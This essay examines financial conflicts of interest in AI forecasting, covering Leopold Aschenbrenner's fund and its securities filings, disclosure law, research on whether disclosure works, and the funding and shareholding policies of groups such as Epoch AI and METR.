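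The conflict of interest also extends to the figures, because they come from Anthropic. Anthropic benefits when investors believe that Claude is transforming its research, and the fund owns part of Anthropic. The conflict therefore remains even for a reader who discounts Aschenbrenner's own judgement and trusts only the company's data, although METR's outside analysis of those data helps.

### Washington

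Government policy could move the value of the fund's holdings more than any letter. A government that changes the rules on power stations or buys into a chip maker can add billions of dollars to a company's value. Goldman reports that policymakers and national security staff passed the essays around, that Aschenbrenner holds private discussions with policymakers, and that Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, praised the essays on social media. This is good evidence that officials read the essays, but Goldman names no official who made a decision because of them.

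In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to build AGI on the model of the Manhattan Project. This was the closest match in Washington to what Aschenbrenner had proposed five months earlier. The commission may have got the idea partly from him, but its members had worried for years about competition with China, its main subject, and it only makes recommendations.

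*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found in May 2026 that the political changes Aschenbrenner proposed were mostly unfulfilled or reversed. He had wanted the United States to guard its lead over China, but the government loosened its controls on technology exports. Looser controls tend to help Nvidia, which can then sell more chips abroad. The fund reported puts on Nvidia in March 2026, so the change probably did not help the fund either.

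The Intel calls are the most suspicious case. The fund reported calls on about 20 million Intel shares at the end of March 2025. That summer the federal government took a stake in the company, Nvidia then invested $5 billion, and the shares climbed. There is no known evidence that Aschenbrenner asked for the government deal or knew about it in advance, though someone who believed he had influence in the government could suspect it. The government paid for its stake mostly with chip subsidies that Congress had approved in 2022, before he joined OpenAI. A simpler explanation is that he expected the government to care about making chips in the United States and bought options on the obvious American company.

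His advice on energy is harder to assess. He urged looser permitting and more natural gas, but the Trump administration wanted both anyway. To show that the essays made a difference, a critic would need to find an official who changed course after reading them, or a rule that follows his wording. The record fits better with Aaronson's worry that people who want AI at any speed would use the essays to support what they already planned. In that case the fund would still profit from the policies, but Aschenbrenner would have had little to do with them.

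## What investment writers must disclose, and whether disclosure works

No American securities rule required Aschenbrenner to state his holdings in the 2024 essays, and the broader European rule probably wouldn't have either. Disclosure rules mostly cover people who sell advice to clients or recommend particular securities. Someone who tells the general public what AI will do to the economy doesn't have to disclose his investments, as long as he doesn't commit fraud.

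### What a fund manager owes, and to whom

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 forbids an adviser to defraud clients or prospective clients, and courts have interpreted it as requiring advisers to disclose conflicts of interest to them. A federal appeals court held in *Goldstein v. SEC* (2006) that a hedge fund's investors are not its adviser's clients, so Situational Awareness's client is the fund. In 2007 the SEC adopted Rule 206(4)-8, which forbids advisers to mislead a fund's investors or prospective investors but does not protect the wider public.

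Registered advisers also file Form ADV, which anyone can read. According to kiankyars, the firm's March 2026 form shows that Shulman owns between a quarter and a half of the business. It names Bank of America and Goldman Sachs as prime brokers but doesn't list the fund's investments. A brochure filed with the form must describe conflicts, such as employees trading the same shares as the fund, though firms usually do this in general terms. Form 13F does list investments, but in June 2024 the main fund had none to report.

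One securities rule even gave Aschenbrenner a reason to say less about his fund. The fund raised money under Rule 506(b), which is meant to protect investors and bars a fund from advertising its offering to the public. Disclosing that he runs an AI fund is not an offer to sell stakes in it, and he did disclose this on the site's "About" page. But a 165-page argument for the fund's strategy with the fund's name on it could look like an advertisement, so a cautious lawyer might have advised him to keep the name out of the essays, which would leave their readers less informed.

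### The Core Scientific notices

Schedule 13D, the notice for stakes above 5%, demands much more. It is due within five business days and must give the size of the stake, the source of the money and the purpose of the purchase. (Investors who don't want to influence the company can often file a shorter form.)

The fund's stake in Core Scientific passed 5% on 12 August 2025, when it bought 3.1 million shares. It bought another 615,000 the next day and disclosed the stake in Situational Awareness LP's *Schedule 13D* (2025) on 19 August, the last day allowed. The filing lists a month of purchases at prices between $13.19 and $14.90. Under "purpose", the fund used standard wording, saying that it had bought the shares because it believed they were undervalued and that it might buy more or sell at any time. It sold some of them the day after publication. The filing gave readers an account of the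 fund's holdings but almost no information about its next trades.

Situational Awareness LP's *Schedule 13D/A* (2025), filed in October, reported that the fund held 9.4% of Core Scientific. The Energy Mag's *Situational Awareness Raises Core Scientific Stake to 9.4%* (2025) pointed out that Core Scientific's shareholders were due to vote on 30 October on a merger with CoreWeave. The fund had an interest on both sides of the merger, since at the end of September it owned $563 million of CoreWeave shares, options on CoreWeave, and $362 million of Core Scientific.

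Other shareholders could not have learned this from the notice, which covers only the fund's dealings in Core Scientific. The latest 13F they could read was for June and listed no CoreWeave shares. The filing that revealed the CoreWeave stake came out in mid-November, two weeks after shareholders rejected the merger.

The fund's next notice, Situational Awareness LP's *Schedule 13D/A* (2026), reports a stake of 8.1% on 15 July 2026 and 4.4% on 4 August. The usual deadline for reporting a material change is two business days, but the fund published the July figure on 4 August. The delay probably made little difference to readers, because the fund's 13F in May had already shown a stake of 8.2%.

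The notice was more useful about events after 15 July. The fund sold two equal blocks of shares, worth a total of $226 million according to The Energy Mag's *Citadel Discloses Bigger Core Scientific Position After Situational’s $226 Million Sale* (2026). The fund still owned 14.1 million shares five days after agreeing to sell most of its listed portfolio to Citadel.

### Analysts at banks and brokers

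American disclosure rules are strictest for analysts who work for brokers. During the dot-com boom, some of them publicly recommended shares they disparaged in private emails, often because their employers wanted investment-banking business from the companies. Regulation AC, which the SEC adopted in 2003, requires analysts to certify in each research report that the views are their own and to state whether their pay depends on those views.

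Rule 2241 of FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, adds a list of conflicts that each report must disclose. The list includes any financial interest that the analyst or a member of his household has in the company, and any stake of 1% or more that his employer owns. An analyst whose wife owned Anthropic shares would have to disclose that in every report on Anthropic. The rule also requires brokers to stop analysts from trading against their own recommendations.

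Neither rule covers Aschenbrenner, because he doesn't work for a broker. Even a bank analyst could probably have published most of the essays without the list of conflicts. Rule 2241 applies to analysis of companies or industries that is detailed enough to base an investment decision on. It exempts commentary on economic, political or market conditions and advice to hold more or less of a whole sector. The chapter on the trillion-dollar cluster would have been harder to classify, because it discusses TSMC and the utilities.

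### The European rule

Article 20 of the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation applies more broadly, requiring anyone who produces or passes on an investment recommendation to present it objectively and disclose their interests. A recommendation can be implicit and can include an opinion about a share's future price. The rule applies wherever the writer lives if the security trades in the EU, as many American shares do on German exchanges.

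But the regulation covers professional recommenders even if they only hint at an investment, while it covers other writers only if they directly propose one. Aschenbrenner did not tell readers of the essays to buy anything. If a regulator had classed him as a professional, his remark that TSMC's growth forecast was glacial might have counted as a hint. He would then have had to mention his firm, because the detailed rules also require writers to disclose circumstances that could reasonably impair their objectivity.

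Those rules require professionals and self-described experts to state any net position above 0.5% of a company's share capital. The threshold is a poor guide to how much a writer has at stake. The fund's $5.6 billion of Micron shares in June 2026 were about 0.4% of the company, which is below the threshold, though a writer might still have to disclose so large a holding under the general duty.

### Honest advice and secret trading

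The American law on newsletters goes back to Capital Gains Research Bureau, a small publisher that mailed a monthly report to about 5,000 subscribers at $18 a year. Six times in 1960, it bought a stock shortly before recommending it as a long-term investment, then sold at a profit when the price rose a few days later. Traders call this scalping. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the SEC could make the publisher disclose the practice to its subscribers.

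The publisher argued that it had honestly believed its advice. The Court held that this did not matter, because an adviser who profits from a quick jump in a share's price may recommend the share for that reason without realising it. The justices drew on an SEC study from the 1930s, in which a leading adviser said he would emphasise subconscious motives. The same reasoning applies to the defence that Aschenbrenner is sincere.

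But the remedy required the publisher to disclose only its dealings in recommended shares just before and after each recommendation, not everything it owned.

Twenty-two years later, in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court limited who counts as an adviser. Christopher Lowe had lost his registration after several convictions, one for misappropriating a client's money, but he kept publishing newsletters. The largest had between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers. The Court ruled that he could continue without registering because the Act does not cover genuine publications that offer the same impersonal advice to everyone. Three justices thought Lowe was an adviser but that the First Amendment protected him anyway.

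The exemption has conditions that matter for a writer who also runs a fund. The Court described a genuine publication as containing disinterested commentary, and there was no evidence that Lowe had traded the shares he discussed. The Court also noted that his newsletters did not seem timed to market events. The exemption does not cover publications that advisers send out in the normal course of serving clients, such as Aschenbrenner's investor letters. His essays did not need the exemption because they were free, and the Act defines an adviser as someone who gives advice about securities for compensation.

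### "May trade" and "will trade"

A writer who isn't an investment adviser can still commit securities fraud by misleading readers about his own trading. On 1 June 2026 a Los Angeles jury convicted Andrew Left, a short seller who published research under the name Citron, on 13 of 17 counts. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Activist Short Seller Convicted for $21M Stock Market Manipulation Scheme*, Left took a position, published a dramatic price target, and closed the position as soon as the price moved, often with orders he had placed in advance. Prosecutors put his profits at more than $21 million.

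Andrew Left's fraud lay in what he told readers about himself. After attacking the streaming company Roku, for example, he claimed to be watching it "from the side", according to Bloomberg's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers*. Prosecutors said he had made $700,000 from shorting it that day. Their case did not depend on showing that his research was wrong, and Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* (2026) explains that regulators did pursue some of the companies he attacked.

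Left's reports carried a disclaimer that he might trade at any time. Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print* reports that prosecutors said he knew he *would* trade and should have told readers so. The legal theory is that a commentator has no general duty to reveal his plans, but if he discusses his position, he must not tell only half the truth. Fenwick traces this to *SEC v. Gallagher* (2023), in which a New York court held that someone who publicly recommends shares may not hide a present intention to trade against that recommendation.

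Courts may yet reject this theory. Carson Block, who runs the short-selling firm Muddy Waters, argues that the judge borrowed it from a case about companies' own registration statements, and that Left owed no fiduciary duty to people on Twitter. Left argued before the trial that forcing him to announce his trades would be compelled speech. In Semafor's *Short seller Andrew Left will appeal fraud conviction*, he said the case matters for free speech. Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Left Seeks Mistrial Over ‘Unusual’ Courtroom Error* (2026) reports that he also asked for a mistrial because the jury had filled in an outdated verdict form and convicted him of an extra charge that was never tried.

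Like the jury, other courts have ruled against traders. In October 2025 a federal appeals court revived charges against traders accused of misleading social media followers about their own trading, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andrew Left Case Maps New Fraud Frontier* (2026). Law360's *Penny Stock Trader Loses Bid For New 'Scalping' Trial* reports that a New York judge denied a new trial to a man found liable for $2.5 million of scalping.

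Short sellers have responded by rewriting their disclaimers. Muddy Waters used to warn that it intended to start closing a substantial majority of its position on publication, and it has now added "possibly all". Kerrisdale Capital told readers to assume that it had shorted lots of the stock immediately before publishing and would buy lots of it back immediately afterwards. Such a broad warning protects the writer in court, but it is the same on every report, so readers can't use it to tell a quick trade from a lasting conviction.

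### The essays and the letter compared

The table shows how these rules apply to the general essays of June 2024 and to the letter of November 2026, which names many of the fund's investments.

| Rule | Essays, June 2024 | Investor letter, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment Advisers Act | Free general commentary, so probably not covered | Covered: the firm must not mislead the fund's investors |
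| Form 13F | The main fund had nothing to report | Requires a quarterly list of US-listed holdings, separate from the letter |
| Schedule 13D | No stake above 5% | Applies to any stake above 5%, whether or not the letter mentions it |
| Regulation AC and FINRA Rule 2241 | Author doesn't work for a broker | Author doesn't work for a broker |
| EU Market Abuse Regulation, Article 20 | Probably not a recommendation | Names shares, but addressed to existing investors rather than the public |
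| General ban on securities fraud | Covers lies and half-truths about securities | The same, and strangers who trade on a leaked copy might also rely on it |

Readers of the essays would have learned very little from a statement of holdings, since the main fund had none. A statement of Aschenbrenner's plans would have been far more useful, because he had founded a firm to invest in AGI and expected chip, memory and power companies to gain most. He told Patel roughly this but did not put it in the essays.

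The letter's list of investments already gives clients much of what a disclosure rule would require. In the EU, someone who passes on another person's recommendation must also disclose his own interests. Under those rules, the stock analyst who posted the full letter online might have owed the public more disclosure than Aschenbrenner did.

### The jar of coins

All these rules assume that people who know about a conflict of interest can allow for it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this assumption in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Students briefly saw several jars of coins from a distance and guessed the value of each, earning more for accurate guesses. Advisers could study each jar up close before sending a guesser a suggested value.

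Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and the others if it was high. Only some of the guessers advised by the second group knew about this incentive. The averages below are in dollars and rounded.

| What the adviser was paid for | Adviser's suggestion | Guesser's answer | Amount the guesser took off |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16 | $14 | $2 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | $20 | $17 | $3 |
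| A high guess, disclosed | $24 | $18 | $6 |

Disclosure led guessers to take about $3 more off the advice, but the advisers had raised it by about $4. The warned guessers therefore gave higher answers than the unwarned ones. They also made larger errors and earned less money, while their advisers earned more.

Cain and his colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate to make up for how much they expect listeners to discount their advice, and may also feel free to exaggerate because listeners have had fair warning. Listeners find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it, even if they know they should.

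Disclosure helps readers only if it makes them discount the writer's claims by more than it makes the writer exaggerate them. It may not, and readers can't easily check, because they never see what the writer would have written without the disclosure.

### Later experiments

The same three researchers found a similar effect with house prices instead of coins in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but were more likely to follow it, because refusing would have implied that the adviser was corrupt. This pressure weakened when people could decide in private, so it should hardly affect someone reading an essay alone, though it might affect an investor who meets the fund manager in person.

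Other experiments disagree about how far disclosure harms listeners. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters state their result in the title of their 2013 paper, *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps*. When Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) let listeners pay to punish advisers, disclosure reduced the bias. The coin experiment had no such penalty, and its advisers were anonymous students with no reputation to lose. Aschenbrenner publishes under his own name and makes dated predictions, so he has more reason than they did to restrain himself, at least on claims that people can check soon.

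Disclosure also works better when the writer can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept an incentive that would bias them. Those who would have to disclose the incentive were more likely to turn it down, and they gave better advice as a result. An analyst can avoid owning the shares he covers, but Aschenbrenner could remove his conflict only by giving up the fund or the forecasting.

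Field evidence suggests that plain disclosure may do very little. Susannah Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised trial with 1,903 patients at the Cleveland Clinic. Before their appointments, some of the patients received letters disclosing their doctors' payments from industry. The letters made patients better informed about the payments but had no detectable effect on their trust in the doctors. The patients may have judged correctly that the payments were harmless, or they may not have known what to do with the information.

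### What investors do with conflicted advice

*Are Small Investors Naive about Incentives?* (2007), by Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar, is a larger test, with real money at stake. It compares analysts' recommendations with trades on the New York Stock Exchange from the 1990s and early 2000s. Malmendier and Shanthikumar couldn't see who was trading, so they treated trades below about $20,000 as coming from small investors and those above about $50,000 as coming from large ones.

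Analysts in that period seldom told anyone to sell, so a "hold" was really a bad review.

| Recommendation | Large traders | Small traders |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | bought | bought |
| Buy | did not react | bought |
| Hold | sold | did not react |

The large traders treated every rating as one step lower than stated, while the small traders took the ratings literally. The large traders discounted ratings further when the analyst's employer had helped the company issue its shares. The small traders did not, even though investors could find out about such ties from public records. The study did not directly test disclosure, because it did not compare reports that stated the conflict with similar reports that left it out.

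Michael Mikhail, Beverly Walther and Richard Willis found in *When Security Analysts Talk, Who Listens?* (2007) that small investors tended to buy after analysts changed a recommendation, even when the change was a downgrade. They lost money on these trades, while large investors who traded after recommendation changes made money.

Anup Agrawal and Mark Chen disagree, at least about the market as a whole. In *Do Analyst Conflicts Matter?* (2008), they studied recommendations from 1994 to 2003 and measured each analyst's conflict of interest by the share of the employer's revenue that came from investment banking. Analysts with larger conflicts were more optimistic. But share prices reacted less to their upgrades, and the shares they recommended did no worse over the following year than those recommended by analysts with smaller conflicts. Agrawal and Chen concluded that conflicted analysts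 had not systematically misled investors.

Both results can be true because large investors mostly set prices. If they discount biased advice correctly, share prices will be about right on average, but a small investor who believes the advice will still hold too many of the wrong shares. This suggests that professional investors who read Aschenbrenner will allow for his financial interests reasonably well, while someone who reads a summary on X may not.

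Disclosure rules may have changed what analysts wrote more than how investors read it. From 2002, brokers had to publish the percentage of their ratings that were buys, holds and sells, so anyone could see when a firm hardly ever recommended selling. Brad Barber and colleagues found in *Buys, Holds, and Sells* (2006) that "buy" ratings fell from 74% in mid-2000 to 42% in mid-2003, while "sell" ratings rose from 2% to 17%. Falling share prices must explain some of that change, as must the $1.4 billion settlement that regulators reached with ten large firms in 2003, which also separated research from investment banking.

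The evidence closest to a fund manager's case comes from Seeking Alpha, a website whose mostly amateur analysts must disclose whether they own the shares they discuss. *Skin in the Game* (2019), by John Campbell, Matthew DeAngelis and James Moon, found that share prices responded more strongly to the tone of an article on the site when its author had disclosed a position. Investors apparently treated the stake more as a sign of conviction than as a reason for doubt.

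If that is typical, disclosing the fund more prominently in the essays might have made them more persuasive. But not every disclosed position deserves trust. In *Short and Distort* (2020), Joshua Mitts examined 1,720 negative articles by pseudonymous authors on the same site. The companies' shares fell and then rebounded sharply, a pattern consistent with manipulation. These authors were under the same disclosure policy as everyone else, but they could switch to a new pseudonym when the old one lost credibility.

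More specific disclosure would help readers more, but it could cost the fund money. To judge a passage about memory chips, a reader would want to know whether the fund gains if chip prices rise, roughly how much it has at stake, and whether it plans to trade soon. Short sellers used that kind of information against Aschenbrenner in July 2026. He could safely disclose the general direction of his bets and name his largest private holding, which nobody can easily short before it lists. Publishing the size and timing of his trades in small companies would help other traders far more than it would help readers decide whether to believe his forecast.

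## What other forecasters disclose

Most people who forecast AI don't manage money, so they could tell readers what they own without helping rival traders, but few do. The main forecasting groups are fairly open about who pays them but say almost nothing about the shares their staff hold.

### The forecasting groups

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence within three years. On its website, it describes itself as a nonprofit funded mostly by the Survival and Flourishing Fund and "a major individual donor", whom it doesn't name. It doesn't mention whether its staff own AI shares, and it has no known public policy on the question.

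The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly gives away the money of Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. *AI 2027* therefore depends partly on a donor who gains when Anthropic does. *The wealth of many donors to AI safety is pretty correlated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as a common problem. A donor might favour a pause in AI development, for example, but only after his Anthropic shares have risen tenfold. Planning to give the profits away doesn't remove the bias, because he will still want more to give. In this case, though, the money paid for a scenario in which one of the two endings is human extinction, which is unlikely to encourage people to buy AI shares.

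A charity also has to interest donors in its forecasts. In an appeal on the funding site Manifund, the AI Futures Project said there was a 25–50% chance that it would write new endings for AI 2027. It especially liked the idea of an ending with longer timelines, to show that its staff weren't confident of AGI by 2027. The scenario's title had presumably made many readers think they were.

Epoch AI collects data on chips, computing power and AI performance that many forecasters rely on. Its *Funders* page gives a date and amount for nearly every donation of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given Epoch AI about $47.8 million since 2022, nearly half in one grant in October 2026. Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 in January 2025 for a pilot of a new benchmark, and Carl Shulman gave $100,000 in 2023.

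Epoch is less precise about its contracts. It names some organisations it has worked with, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic and the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia Capital Global Equities, but gives no sums. It has written private reports for some clients while releasing the underlying data to everyone, according to Epoch AI's *What is Epoch*, so those clients get an interpretation that the public doesn't.

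Epoch also invests some of its own money in semiconductor and AI shares, reasoning that the gains would come in the futures where its work matters most. This is the mission hedging that Hillebrandt described. Epoch AI's *Our Funding*, an earlier version of the page, disclosed this under the heading "Conflict of Interest", while the current version does so in an answer to a frequently asked question. Neither version lists the shares, their value or what employees own themselves. If Epoch held $2 million in such shares, a 10% rise would bring in $200,000, a small temptation for an organisation with its budget, but readers can't do this calculation with the real figure.

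METR tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks and how likely their developers are to lose control of them. METR's *Why donate* notes that many forecasts center on its finding that the length of task AI agents can complete has doubled about every seven months. METR reports on its "About" page that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. Its earlier rule was less strict. Beth Barnes explained in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from lab employees as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

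METR uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies it assesses, which Barnes listed as a conflicting incentive. Some of its donors work at Jane Street, the trading firm that invested in Situational Awareness. METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies. It publishes the details in a separate policy. Its summary of that policy doesn't mention staff shareholdings.

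Metaculus, which combines forecasts from thousands of volunteers, has been funded by grants and by fees from organisations that sponsor forecasting contests. Its users can forecast under pseudonyms, and no known public rule requires them or the staff to declare AI shares. Averaging many forecasts reduces the effect of any one person's bias, but it can't remove a bias that most forecasters share. People who follow AI closely enough to forecast it probably own more AI shares than the average investor.

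About 30 governments back the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, and the British government supplies its secretariat. The report names its contributors and their institutions. It isn't known to publish their shareholdings, though disclosure matters less for a review of evidence than for a prediction with a date.

Organisations in related fields have gone further. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, bars anyone with a financial interest in a developer from helping to evaluate it, according to its *Our norms*. The research group FAR.AI limits revenue from for-profit AI developers to 10% of its total, according to *We are committed to transparency*. Staff at Coefficient Giving may not trade shares that are on a restricted list.

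Transformer, a newsletter about AI policy, has the strictest rules. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* bars staff from owning or betting on shares in companies the newsletter covers, and from owning AI funds. A reporter whose spouse works for an AI company can't cover that company directly and must disclose the marriage when writing about its competitors. This rule would prevent Aschenbrenner from covering Anthropic directly.

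In *Policy Change*, the technology writer Tae Kim told subscribers that a ban on owning individual technology shares had meant missing large gains on companies the newsletter had recommended, including Dell and AMD. Kim now reserves the right to buy such shares and will disclose any position in a company an article covers, "as a measure of conviction". The investors in the Seeking Alpha study also read disclosures as a sign of conviction.

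### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch's most serious failure of disclosure concerned OpenAI's support for its FrontierMath benchmark, not shares. Epoch released FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of unpublished mathematics problems so hard that the best models of the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. Around the same time, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for supporting the benchmark.

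Few people noticed the line until January 2025, when a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong pointed it out and added that many of the mathematicians who had written the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. According to Eulerpool's *Transparency in AI Research* (2025), critics mainly objected that OpenAI had used the test to show off a new model while the public did not know it had helped pay for the test.

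OpenAI could see most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, replied that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. He also admitted that the contract had stopped Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for permission to tell the contributors.

A verbal promise is hard to check, so Epoch was also preparing a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. A model that had memorised answers should do worse on those. But with only 50 problems, chance alone would typically shift the score of a model that solves 25% of such problems by about 6 percentage points (√(0.25 × 0.75 / 50) ≈ 0.06). The set could expose a model that had learned most of the other answers, but it could easily miss one that had gained 5 points from seeing them.

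When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI reported in December. Epoch suggested innocent reasons for the gap: OpenAI had tested a different version of the model, had probably let it use more computing power, and had used a different selection of problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the benchmark. Still, a forecaster who predicted an earlier date for AGI because of the December score would have wanted to know who paid for the test and who had the answers.

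Epoch now promises to disclose "any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry", which covers both facts it had withheld. Its list of 2026 projects with OpenAI includes an audit of the FrontierMath data. No policy on staff shareholdings would have caught this conflict of interest, which arose from a contract.

### Citrini's crisis of 2028

On 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small firm that sells investment research on the newsletter site Substack, published an essay written as if in June 2028. In its scenario, AI replaces so many office workers that consumer spending collapses, unemployment passes 10% and share prices crash. James van Geelen, Citrini's founder, wrote it with Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur.

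The next day, the S&P 500 lost more than 1% and bank shares had their worst session since April 2025, according to Fahrutdinov's *"Alchemist" who earned 200%*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that DoorDash, a delivery company the essay had described as vulnerable, fell 6.6%, and that Visa and American Express fell by single-digit percentages. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

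The essay was only partly responsible for the market's fall. The European Union and India had just suspended trade talks with the United States. Software shares fell 4.7% on renewed fears about AI, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update*. But IBM fell the most in the index, losing 13%, and traders blamed news about Anthropic's Claude. DoorDash is better evidence of the essay's effect, because the essay named it and it fell about five points more than the market. Van Geelen thought the essay had set off a reaction among investors who were already nervous.

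A writer who had shorted $10 million of DoorDash shares on the Friday would have gained $660,000 by Monday's close. Van Geelen told Bloomberg that Citrini had no short positions in DoorDash, American Express or the software company ServiceNow, all of which the essay mentioned. Its model portfolio included Nvidia, Alphabet and two Asian chip companies, Macronix and MediaTek, and critics had accused the firm of being too optimistic. That defence is fairly convincing, but the scenario wasn't entirely bad for Nvidia shareholders, because it describes a world in which AI works extremely well and companies keep buying more of it.

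However, the defence came after the fall. OODA Loop's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* reproduces the essay's preface, in which Citrini called the piece "a scenario, not a prediction", said it was meant to explore a neglected risk, and credited Shah with the original question. The preface doesn't list any positions. Subscribers could pay to see Citrini's portfolio, but the essay was free, so the largest group of readers knew least about what the firm owned.

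Shah's financial interests were different. eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI* says that he runs Littlebird, which makes an AI assistant, and that people might accuse him of promoting views that benefit him financially. The Citrini essay depicts AI agents taking over much of the economy, and Littlebird sells an AI agent. Van Geelen's statement about short positions covered Citrini, not Shah.

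Four days later, Citadel Securities published a rebuttal. The company is Ken Griffin's trading firm and a sister of the hedge fund that would later buy Aschenbrenner's portfolio. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises the rebuttal as arguing that Citrini had ignored basic macroeconomics. Citadel Securities trades a very wide range of shares every day, so it had a financial stake too.

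In May, news of Aschenbrenner's holdings seems to have moved the share prices of two small companies. Citrini's essay probably moved those of several large ones, even though van Geelen was a much less famous forecaster than Aschenbrenner. If so, that suggests a vivid story about named companies is more likely to move prices than a general argument that AGI is near.

### Equity in the labs

Employees of AI companies make some of the best-known AI forecasts. Readers normally know where these forecasters work but seldom know how much money they have at stake. At Anthropic's listing value of $1.5 trillion, someone with 0.001% of the company owns $15 million of shares.

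Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has forecast AI systems equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a few years, and is one of the company's largest individual shareholders. In January 2026 he wrote that he and the other co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. A founder with $5 billion would still keep $1 billion, and might care a great deal about what the donated $4 billion could do.

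People in AI safety disagree about whether employees who judge their own company's risks should hold its shares. Opponents argue that these employees can affect the company's value far more than ordinary investors can, so owning an index fund full of AI shares is a much smaller problem. Others reply that taking equity away would mean a huge pay cut for safety staff alone and would push good researchers towards making AI more powerful instead. Some employees don't believe the shares affect their judgement, and most of the doctors and analysts in earlier disputes thought the same about themselves.

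Former employees can keep their shares for years. Barnes, who founded METR after working at OpenAI, sold all of hers in 2023 to avoid a real or apparent conflict with METR's work. The sale took longer than she wanted because OpenAI allowed sales only occasionally and didn't let her donate the shares or give them to a colleague. In 2021, she had signed a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity.

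OpenAI's exit agreements gave former staff another reason to be careful. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in May 2024 that departing staff had to promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise, or risk losing their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, refused to sign, although he said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity. The AI Futures Project's website doesn't say whether Kokotajlo still owns his.

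*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, listed former employees in policy and oversight jobs who might have been bound by a non-disparagement agreement. The author then had to remove several names, including METR's head of policy and the research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute, because those people had never signed one. Barnes, who had signed one and was later released from it, doubted that fear for her shares had ever changed what she said. She thought confidentiality agreements and the labs' informal power over former colleagues did more to discourage criticism, and neither would appear on a list of shareholdings.

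Employees can also bet on what they know. Suppose a prediction market sells a contract that pays $1 if a lab releases a new model this month, at a price of 20 cents. An employee who knows the release is coming this month can turn $1,000 into $5,000, and will look like a very good forecaster to anyone who sees only their record. Bets therefore reveal a person's beliefs best when everyone involved has only public information. OpenAI forbids its staff to use confidential information for personal gain, and Wired reported in February 2026 that the company had dismissed an employee for doing so on prediction markets. Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, bans trading on inside information, and Coefficient Giving's rules on personal investments also cover prediction markets.

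### Economists and doctors

After the 2008 financial crisis, Jessica Carrick-Hagenbarth and Gerald Epstein examined 19 prominent academic financial economists who had campaigned for particular banking reforms (*Dangerous Interconnectedness*, 2012). Most had paid or official roles with private financial firms, and they rarely mentioned these roles in their papers or to the press. After an early version of the paper circulated in 2010, around 300 economists signed a letter asking the American Economic Association for a code of ethics.

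The association adopted a disclosure policy in January 2012. Authors in its journals must name every "interested party" that has paid them $10,000 or more in the previous three years. An interested party is anyone with a financial, ideological or political stake in the subject. Authors must also disclose positions on relevant boards, the interests of close relatives and partners, and whether anyone outside had the right to review the paper before publication. Under these rules, Epoch would have had to disclose OpenAI's money when it first published, and Aschenbrenner would have had to mention his wife's job in a paper about Anthropic.

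The policy is weaker on Aschenbrenner's main financial interest. It mainly covers payments and roles, so an author who had only bought chip shares might not have to disclose them. The association also urges economists to follow the same principles in newspaper columns, broadcasts and testimony. These are much closer to Aschenbrenner's essays than journal articles are, but the association has no way to enforce the principles there.

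The standard disclosure form for medical journals, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, has a separate entry for stock or stock options, as well as entries for grants, consulting fees, patents and other interests. It covers the previous 36 months. Authors name each company but don't have to give amounts, so a $500 shareholding looks the same as a $5 million one.

In 1990 the *New England Journal of Medicine* went beyond disclosure and began refusing editorials and review articles by anyone with a financial interest in a company whose product they discussed. It relaxed the rule in 2002 to cover only significant interests, because the editors had trouble finding experts who qualified. AI forecasting would have the same problem, probably worse, because so many of the people who understand frontier AI have worked for the companies that build it.

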